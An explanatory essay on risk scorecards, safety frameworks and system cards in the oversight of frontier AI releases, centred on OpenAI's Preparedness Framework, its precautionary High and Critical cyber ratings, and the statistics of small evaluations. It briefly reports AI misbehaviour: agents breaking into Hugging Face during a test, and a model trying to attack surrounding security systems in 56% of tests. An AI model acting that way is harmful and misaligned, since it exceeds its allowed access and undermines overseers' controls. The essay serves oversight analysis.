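# Risk scorecards and safety reports in the oversight of frontier AI releases

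## What risk scorecards are and how they came to accompany AI releases

A risk scorecard is a table that rates an AI model's risk or capability in each of several categories, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company that built the model usually fills in the table from its own tests and publishes it with the model's safety report. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is a typical example. OpenAI rated the model low in three categories and borderline medium in a fourth, persuasion. Beside the ratings, it printed its rule that a model can be released only if it scores medium or below with its protections in place.

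So OpenAI both wrote the rule and judged whether its own model met it. Governments, journalists and the public still read such documents because they often have little other information when a company releases a new model.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an online archive's copy of the promises sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul, similarly defines frontier models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it stopped being one when better models overtook it. Several laws use the computing power that went into training as their measure, which is easier to check.

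Release means making a model available outside the company, and it comes in degrees. A developer can give access to a few vetted customers, or open the model to everyone through a website while keeping it on its own servers. It can also publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and run. Access sometimes widens sooner than the developer planned. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 survey of release options, Stability AI first offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

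Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before a release or without one, such as when engineers use a new model to write the company's own software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses "deployment" to mean releasing a technology for external impact, so the company's limit of medium risk for deployment did not apply to a model that only its own staff used.

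That document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, covers twelve of them. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. In the version METR reviewed, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

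A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, restricting access, and protecting the weights against theft. When OpenAI tested GPT‑4o's speech, it found that the model in rare cases imitated the voice of the person talking to it. The company limited the model to a set of approved voices and added a second program that cuts off the audio when the model departs from them.

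A safety report is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies call it a system card, a model card or a risk report. It may also explain the release decision (whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model) and the reasons for it.

### Ratings of models and grades of companies

Some scorecards are developers' ratings of their own models, and others are grades that outside groups give to companies. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, roughly its readiness to keep AI from threatening humanity's survival. In a narrower assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI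 scored highest, at 83.3%, against an average of 53%. The study counted only evidence that the companies had themselves made public, so they got no credit for work they kept private.

A government can also assess a model directly. The UK created an AI Safety Institute that tests frontier models, and at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided this access.

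It is easy to run these together, and a reader who does so will draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's 83.3% is no evidence that GPT‑4o is safe, since Wang and colleagues graded promises and tested no models. Nor is GPT‑4o's low rating for cybersecurity evidence that OpenAI guards its weights well. (On security of weights the 16 companies averaged 17%, though some may have kept quiet about their defences for good reason.)

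### From model cards to Seoul

The safety report grew out of the model card, a much simpler document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record of who made it, what it was for, what people should not use it for, and how well it performed for different groups of people. They were worried about bias, and cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and whose later research showed higher error rates for darker-skinned women. People had discovered such faults only after companies had put the systems to use. The paper's two sample cards describe a smile detector and a detector of abusive comments, neither of which was dangerous enough for anyone to consider withholding it.

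OpenAI faced that choice a few months later with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, explains why the company published only the smallest of four versions in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released a second version in May, a third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size), in November. During those nine months, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with the company.

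Solaiman and colleagues gave reasons for the final release that were specific enough to dispute. They had found people discussing misuse but little sign of anyone carrying it out, and they had seen useful applications, such as grammar correction and code completion. They also thought that withholding the last version would achieve little, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could replicate it. They conceded that their monitoring could miss a state-backed group. OpenAI had not set in advance a level of danger at which it would withhold the model. Solaiman and colleagues wrote only that examples of misuse would affect the timing.

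OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, of March 2023, brought the two practices together on a larger scale. The company had engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields from chemistry to law to probe the model, and it compared an early version, with few safeguards, with the version it launched. A preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, indicated that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were brittle in some cases and that the card was not comprehensive, and it left image capabilities and custom training out of scope. The card gave readers a good deal of information about what the testers had found, but it contained no risk levels, so readers could not use it to tell how much danger would have been too much.

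Governments then began to ask for such documents. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. The fact sheet, in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes promises to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on their capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Wang and colleagues point out that the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4.

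On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported that the companies and the White House had not detailed who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). Two years later, Wang and colleagues concluded that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the promises or inform the public about them.

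Ahead of the Bletchley summit, the British government encouraged developers to be more systematic by publishing their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that publication would let outsiders see how companies were putting their voluntary commitments into practice and let companies learn from one another. The first safety framework had appeared in September 2023.

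OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December and included the company's first scorecard. Aleksander Madry, the head of OpenAI's preparedness team, had described the plan to US senators in a written statement while the work was still under way. The published scorecard was a template with rows for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, model autonomy and "unknown unknowns", each rated before and after safeguards. OpenAI marked every entry as illustrative, and none was the score of a real model. The framework's clause on visibility let OpenAI's board and staff see the reports and decisions but did not mention the public.

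Still, the template linked levels of danger to decisions, which the GPT-4 card had not done. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, a news report on the launch, says that Madry, whose team had four people at the time, hoped every company would do some form of this and suggested that it could also be a model for regulation.

The idea spread, at least on paper, at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below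 the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out these commitments, but they could withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm from revealing it was out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should then share the withheld details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The copy in AGORA names nobody other than the company to judge what is disproportionate or appropriate. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all", so a company could keep this promise by reporting that no outsiders take part. Belfield (2025) started from these promises in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* and asked which outside party should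 get which information.

In the UK government's press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI said he expected this disclosure to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and to support informed policy. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said the public and government leaders could not see enough to assess the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the step but said regulation would have to accompany it.

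Companies only partly delivered on the commitments. By December 2025, according to METR, twenty companies had signed them and twelve developers had published frameworks. Before the French summit, OpenAI cited its score ceilings in its account of how it was meeting its commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) renamed the scorecard a "Capabilities Report" and reduced the levels to two, high and critical, but the practice continued under the new name.

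### Who reads them, and for what

Mitchell and colleagues listed the intended readers of the model card, including policymakers who want to know how a system may fail people, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, and individuals who suffer its effects and may want a remedy. Documentation for frontier models has additional readers, who face harder decisions.

A regulator has to decide whether a company has followed its own framework, or the law where disclosure laws now exist, so it needs claims precise enough to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve developers, found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify, and concluded that current frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own risk management than for accountability to outsiders. Legislators have to decide whether voluntary promises are enough or whether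 to compel companies. One good report from one company is not enough for that decision, because they need to compare companies with each other and over time.

Government testers have to judge a model before its public release, so a report published on release day comes too late to help them choose tests. They need access to the model and an account of what the developer has already tried. Journalists mostly work after the release, comparing what a company did with what it had promised. They can do this only if the promises are dated and stay online.

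Customers need to know whether a model suits their purpose and what they should not use it for. Some evidence suggests that documentation influences their choices. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. But downloads are a loose guide to how a bank or a hospital chooses a frontier model, and cards may attract users by being helpful rather than by being candid about danger. Members of the public have less technical knowledge than any of these readers and no access to the tests. Yet they bear part of the risk whether or not they use the model, and as voters they decide how much to leave to companies.

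All of them depend on what a reader can infer from a rating that a developer gives its own model, and on whether publishing the reasons for a release helps other people scrutinise it.

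## How a developer turns test results into a risk rating

To rate a model's risk, a developer first works out how the model could help cause a disaster and describes the ability it would need. The developer then looks for tests of that ability and asks a group of its own staff to interpret the results and reach a rating. The rating determines which safeguards the model needs, and the company's leaders decide whether to release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example of these steps because the company has published two versions of it and applied them to many models.

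### From a threat to a test

In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without human help. Each category had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), each with a description of what a model could do.

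In the biological weapons scenario, someone who wants to make a weapon gets the knowledge they lack from the model. A Low model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model meaningfully helps experts. A High model meaningfully helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or lets an expert develop a new kind of threat. A Critical model could help anyone, or could carry out the whole process itself if someone connected it to laboratory equipment. The rating largely rises with the number of people who could do harm with the model's help, and there are far more biology undergraduates than weapons experts.

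The other categories had different criteria. In cybersecurity, a Medium model made skilled attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. A High model could develop valuable exploits (working attacks on flaws in software) against well-defended targets with no human involved. In persuasion, Medium meant writing as convincing as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, and High meant the influence of a "country-wide change agent", which seems hard to test for. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

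Testers cannot directly observe whether a model would help a terrorist, so they use substitute tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) describes one set for biology. Experts wrote questions about the five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix laboratory problems. OpenAI then has to infer from a score on these questions how much the model would help a real novice.

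The company also has to decide which form of the model to test. In 2023 it promised to look for the worst known case by giving the model extra training for the misuse in question and removing its safeguards. It also promised to repeat the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power behind the model more than doubled. The 2025 version treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better prompts or tools.

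Under the 2023 version, OpenAI ran the same tests on the model before and after adding safeguards, and rated its risk each time. The rating before safeguards determined how closely OpenAI had to guard the weights, because someone who stole them could get around the safeguards. The rating after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model.

### Who decides what the results mean

Under the 2023 framework, a Preparedness team did the testing, kept the scorecard and wrote a monthly report. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company assessed the evidence. Its chair then sent the case and a draft of possible next steps to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designated. The leadership made the decision, and the board of directors received the documents and could reverse it.

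The advisory group had little independence from the leadership, which appointed its members and chair. The leadership could also make decisions without the group, and OpenAI wrote explicitly that the group had no power to "filibuster". Within this process, only the board could stop a CEO determined to release a model. The 2025 version kept this arrangement and assigned the board's oversight to its Safety and Security Committee.

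*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines what the framework obliges anyone to do, and objects that it asks but does not require this committee to hold a CEO to account for bypassing risk evaluations. The wording supports the objection, since the committee "can review" decisions and "may" reverse them. However, few companies would give a group of their own employees a veto, and the framework does at least make clear who is responsible for a bad decision.

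It is less clear who now does the testing. The 2025 version lists roles for the advisory group, the leadership and the board committee, but none for the Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The 2025 version gives more detail on how the group decides. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level such as High. If a model scores below them, the group may conclude that it is not High and recommend no further steps. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

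OpenAI provides for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so two competent groups could give different ratings from the same scores. A published rating is therefore an expert opinion, and how much of it outsiders can check depends on how much of the evidence and reasoning the company publishes.

### The release rule, and how o3-mini passed it

The 2023 release rule was simple enough to write as a formula. With the levels in the order Low < Medium < High < Critical, and using the ratings after safeguards, OpenAI could release a model only if

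max(cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy) ≤ Medium

and could develop it further only if the same maximum was at most High. The rule takes the highest rating and ignores the rest, so three Lows could not make up for one High. It was a ceiling and did not oblige OpenAI to release anything.

A safeguard could be a limit on who gets the model. OpenAI gave the example of releasing a model only to trusted parties, which might lower its rating from High to Medium. The rating after safeguards therefore depended on how the model was released, so the same weights could qualify for release to 50 vetted customers but not to the public.

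In early 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a small model trained to reason step by step before it answers. In the system card, OpenAI rated the model before safeguards as Medium for CBRN, persuasion and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity, as its advisory group had recommended. The highest rating was Medium, so the model passed both rules. OpenAI expected safeguards to lower ratings, but o3-mini would have passed even if they had no effect.

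OpenAI's o3-mini was the company's first model to reach Medium for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering than earlier models. It still did poorly on tests of the real-world machine-learning research ability required for a High rating. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had read those results less favourably and chosen High, OpenAI could not have released the model until safeguards lowered the rating.

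GPT-4o, with three Lows and a borderline Medium, had also been rated Medium overall. Someone who saw only the overall ratings would have thought nothing had changed between the two models, although the separate ratings had risen in two further categories.

### What the 2025 version took out of view

When OpenAI cut the levels to High and Critical in April 2025, it also reduced the categories to three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the framework. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not rate. It did the same with the parts of autonomy that concern acting alone for long periods and surviving without human help.

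OpenAI did not rate o3-mini again, but its old ratings indicate roughly what the new format would have shown:

| Category in 2023 | o3-mini's published rating | What the 2025 format would show |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Biological and chemical: below High. Nuclear and radiological: no rating |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Below High |
| Persuasion | Medium | No rating |
| Model autonomy | Medium | AI self-improvement: below High. Other parts: no rating |

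The first real case was similar. The day after the new version appeared, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini. The card reported that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. To learn whether o3 was closer to High than o3-mini had been, a reader had to go through the test results. The card included many of these, such as METR's estimate that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about an hour and a half. But a legislator's assistant could not easily turn that estimate into a level of risk in an afternoon.

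OpenAI explained that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. That is fair to a point, since it could release a model at either level. But a move from Low to Medium also gave people outside the company an early warning that a model was getting closer to High, and a scale that starts at High cannot show this kind of progress. For example, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), by June 2025 the company's models were approaching the High threshold in biology and it was already preparing stronger safeguards.

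OpenAI dropped persuasion because the new version covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow harm to elections that a country could still correct fails the last condition, however large it is. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work, but they do not give the public a rating to compare across models.

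*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* argues more broadly that the framework gives low priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories in an MIT repository. That criticism is a little unfair, because the framework covers only catastrophic risks. A more telling omission is that the framework does not call for tests of whether a model can help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

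OpenAI also dropped the rating after safeguards, calling it a "flawed approach" to rerun the capability tests on a model with safeguards. One likely reason is that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will fail a test made of them, even though a user who gets past the refusals can still get the answers. OpenAI now writes a Safeguards Report for its advisory group, setting out how harm could occur, the safeguards against each path to harm, how well they work and how much risk remains.

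The release rule changed accordingly. In every tracked category, either the model must be below High or its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably a better way to think about safeguards, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They now see a High rating and the company's judgement that the safeguards are enough, instead of a drop from High to Medium that they could question.

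The change was smaller than some press coverage suggested. OpenAI's old ceiling of Medium applied to risk after safeguards, so a model that was High without them could already have qualified for release. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above Medium.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause itself allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in that situation if it first confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A competitor's behaviour can still affect OpenAI's standard, and OpenAI judges whether most of these conditions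 are met.

### High as a precaution

OpenAI first applied the High level in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had rated the previous coding model very capable in cybersecurity but short of High. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its next models were likely to pose a high risk. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule out that it did.

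Tests may show that a model has crossed a threshold or falls well short of it, or they may leave the question open. OpenAI's scale has no level for an open question, and the company rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution because underrating a model would do much more harm than overrating it. Treating a weak model as High puts some customers through needless checks, while treating a strong model as harmless gives attackers a powerful tool without the safeguards meant for it.

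The precautionary High rating had the same effect as any other. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for software developers, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send the riskiest traffic to an older model that is worse at hacking.

So the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex shows which safeguards OpenAI switched on, but does not establish what the model can do. This distinction is easy to lose. Fortune (2026) quoted both the company's careful wording and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this its first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Anyone who uses the dates of High ratings to measure how fast AI is improving should check which ratings were precautionary.

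A developer cannot always determine whether a model has reached a risk threshold, and may give it the higher rating as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says the company was "treating" all three models in a new family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, including Luna, the cheapest. That wording leaves open whether Luna had reached either threshold. A precautionary rating can also weaken a company's incentive to find out, because it gains less from an expensive test if it will apply the safeguards anyway.

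### The first Critical ratings

The 2025 version requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, before any release, and commits OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security for that level. The GPT-5.6 models were below Critical. OpenAI explained that the two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not, in its tests, complete an attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

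On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Six months earlier, the same uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex had led to a High rating. This time the company did not give the higher rating, but it tightened security around Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. "Cannot rule out" therefore does not always lead to the same rating decision, and readers have to look at what the company did next.

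OpenAI published the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

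Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence is unusually close to the wording of the threshold, which a model meets if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. But the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", while the post describes expert trials on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's staff used their judgement to decide whether this narrower evidence met the threshold.

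The wording had also changed since 2023, when this route to Critical required exploits "across all software projects". A handful of trials could not demonstrate that, so the same evidence would have made a weaker case. (In both versions, a model can also reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.) But the 2023 ceiling for release would have been harder to meet, because a model rated Critical before safeguards would have had to come down two levels, to Medium. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had only to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient, and it released Astra on 3 September with less access to its advanced cyber abilities for most users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

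The published evidence on safeguards shows an improvement. In a test with attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when a task was too hard. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The framework requires an "efficacy threshold", in effect a pass mark, for each safeguard, but the post gives none, so readers can't tell why 91.5% is enough. Besides refusals, OpenAI has further layers that watch for misuse and can stop a task.

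It is also unclear how the release fits the commitment to halt. The 2025 version of the framework details the safeguards and security a High model needs but does not yet define the standard for a Critical one. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August the company described stricter controls in blog posts, paused some of Astra's training and continued work that met the new requirements. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether those posts count as specifying a Critical standard.

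On 5 November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. According to the broadcaster CNA, OpenAI said the new model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Critical is the highest rating on the scale, so it cannot show whether GPT-6 Cyber is more dangerous than Astra, or by how much.

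### The promised rewrite

By then, OpenAI had announced that it would change the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 August, gives two reasons: the results from Astra, and an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards in training and deployment. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) calls this a rewrite, a stronger word than OpenAI used.

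There is no sign that a new version had appeared by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practice. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, and the board's committee may oversee them. These look like improvements, particularly the review before internal deployment. But OpenAI has changed its process faster than the document that explains its ratings, so anyone interpreting GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating presumably still has to use definitions from April 2025.

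### Why levels do not translate between companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have their own scales. The versions of Anthropic's policy in force in 2024 and 2025 used AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-3, for example, was a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. OpenAI's High, by contrast, describes what a model can do, and the safeguards follow from it. Anthropic has also made precautionary decisions, as in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

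Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which are easy to confuse with OpenAI's Critical rating. In Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025, one such level for cybersecurity was help that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. That seems closer to OpenAI's High, which is about removing the bottlenecks that limit attackers, than to OpenAI's Critical. If a journalist reported that both companies' models had reached a "critical" level, the models could have very different capabilities.

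Even the most similar thresholds differ in their details. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, in the version METR reviewed, and OpenAI's High threshold in biology both concern people with a basic technical background. Anthropic's includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI no longer rates, and it covers using a weapon as well as making one. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A model could therefore cross one threshold and not the other. Each company also chooses its own tests, decides how much doubt justifies a precaution, and has its own staff make the judgement.

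The companies do borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledged that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing categories drew on a Meta framework. This has made the documents look more alike, but their risk levels still aren't equivalent. Definitions can vary even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for its legal duties, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. For comparing how good two companies' models are at hacking, a test that one outside evaluator ran on both models under the same conditions is more useful than the companies' risk levels.

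## What a rating can establish and where it fails

A well-made rating establishes only that a stated version of a model got a stated result on a stated test. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested it on a simulated attack on a company's network. OpenAI reported in the system card that Sol completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the earlier GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already has access and someone directs it to. It added that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulations.

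A regulator can use a finding like this because its limits are clear. "High in cybersecurity" is a much broader claim. A developer who uses test results to make that claim, or to rule it out, has to assume that the tests brought out the model's full ability, that they resemble real attacks, and that the threshold is in the right place. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four developers and warned that readers may remember a scorecard's label but forget the threshold and test conditions behind it.

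### What ten attempts can show

Even the test result is less precise than it looks, because ten attempts at a task give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate.

Suppose a model fails all ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, assuming that the attempts are independent. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would give such a result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26, so a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could still fail ten times running. After 100 failures in a row, the same calculation gives about 3%. (A handy shortcut, once there are more than about 30 attempts, is to divide three by the number of attempts.)

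In April 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so it doesn't establish that the model succeeds 30% of the time. The table gives one-sided 95% bounds for the results with no successes and two-sided 95% intervals for the others.

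| Result | True success rates that fit it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3% |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 7% to 65% |
| 7 of 10 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 35% to 93% |

The ranges for GPT-5.5 and Sol overlap. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 7% of such comparisons. Sol is probably the better attacker, since it also scored higher on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure.

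The uncertainty has larger consequences once millions of people use a model. A hundred failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 3%, and at that rate a million attempts would produce about 30,000 successes. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Attackers could do better than this because they learn from their failures.

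Developers can get much larger samples for everyday misbehaviour. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed it, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the violations. It forecast that Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. This method is good for estimating the rate of a fairly common fault, but much less useful for estimating how often someone will get help with a biological weapon, because ordinary conversations contain very few serious attempts.

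### How hard the testers tried, and on which version

All these calculations use the model's test performance as the measure of its real ability. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, disputes this in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). He argues that companies often fail to give a model tools it needs, or let it stop too early, and so underestimate what it can do once users fix these problems.

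Stein-Perlman gives the example of Meta, which concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He accepts that the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but its evidence had not supported it.

The number of attempts a model gets can affect its score as much as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on some tasks from RE-Bench, another test of AI research, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman replied that the company should then explain the difference.

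He calls his examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples still show that a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model itself.

OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its results are only a lower bound on the model's abilities. Samadi praises a similar caveat in the card for o1, an earlier OpenAI model, because it keeps the company from claiming more than it measured. That is fair, but a lower bound can only show that a model has a dangerous ability. To show that a model falls below a threshold, a developer also needs some estimate of how much its testers missed.

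A rating can also be wrong because the testers had a different version of the model from the one released. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR had evaluated "earlier checkpoints", copies saved before training is complete. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions and the final candidates, but METR's published estimates came from the early ones. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so practice seems to have improved.

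Even after release, it can become unclear which model a rating covers. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT and kept the previous one in Codex, its coding tool. The update's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two by their month of release, July and August. For a while, "the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either model, so anyone who cites it should give the month.

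### Tests that stand in for real harm

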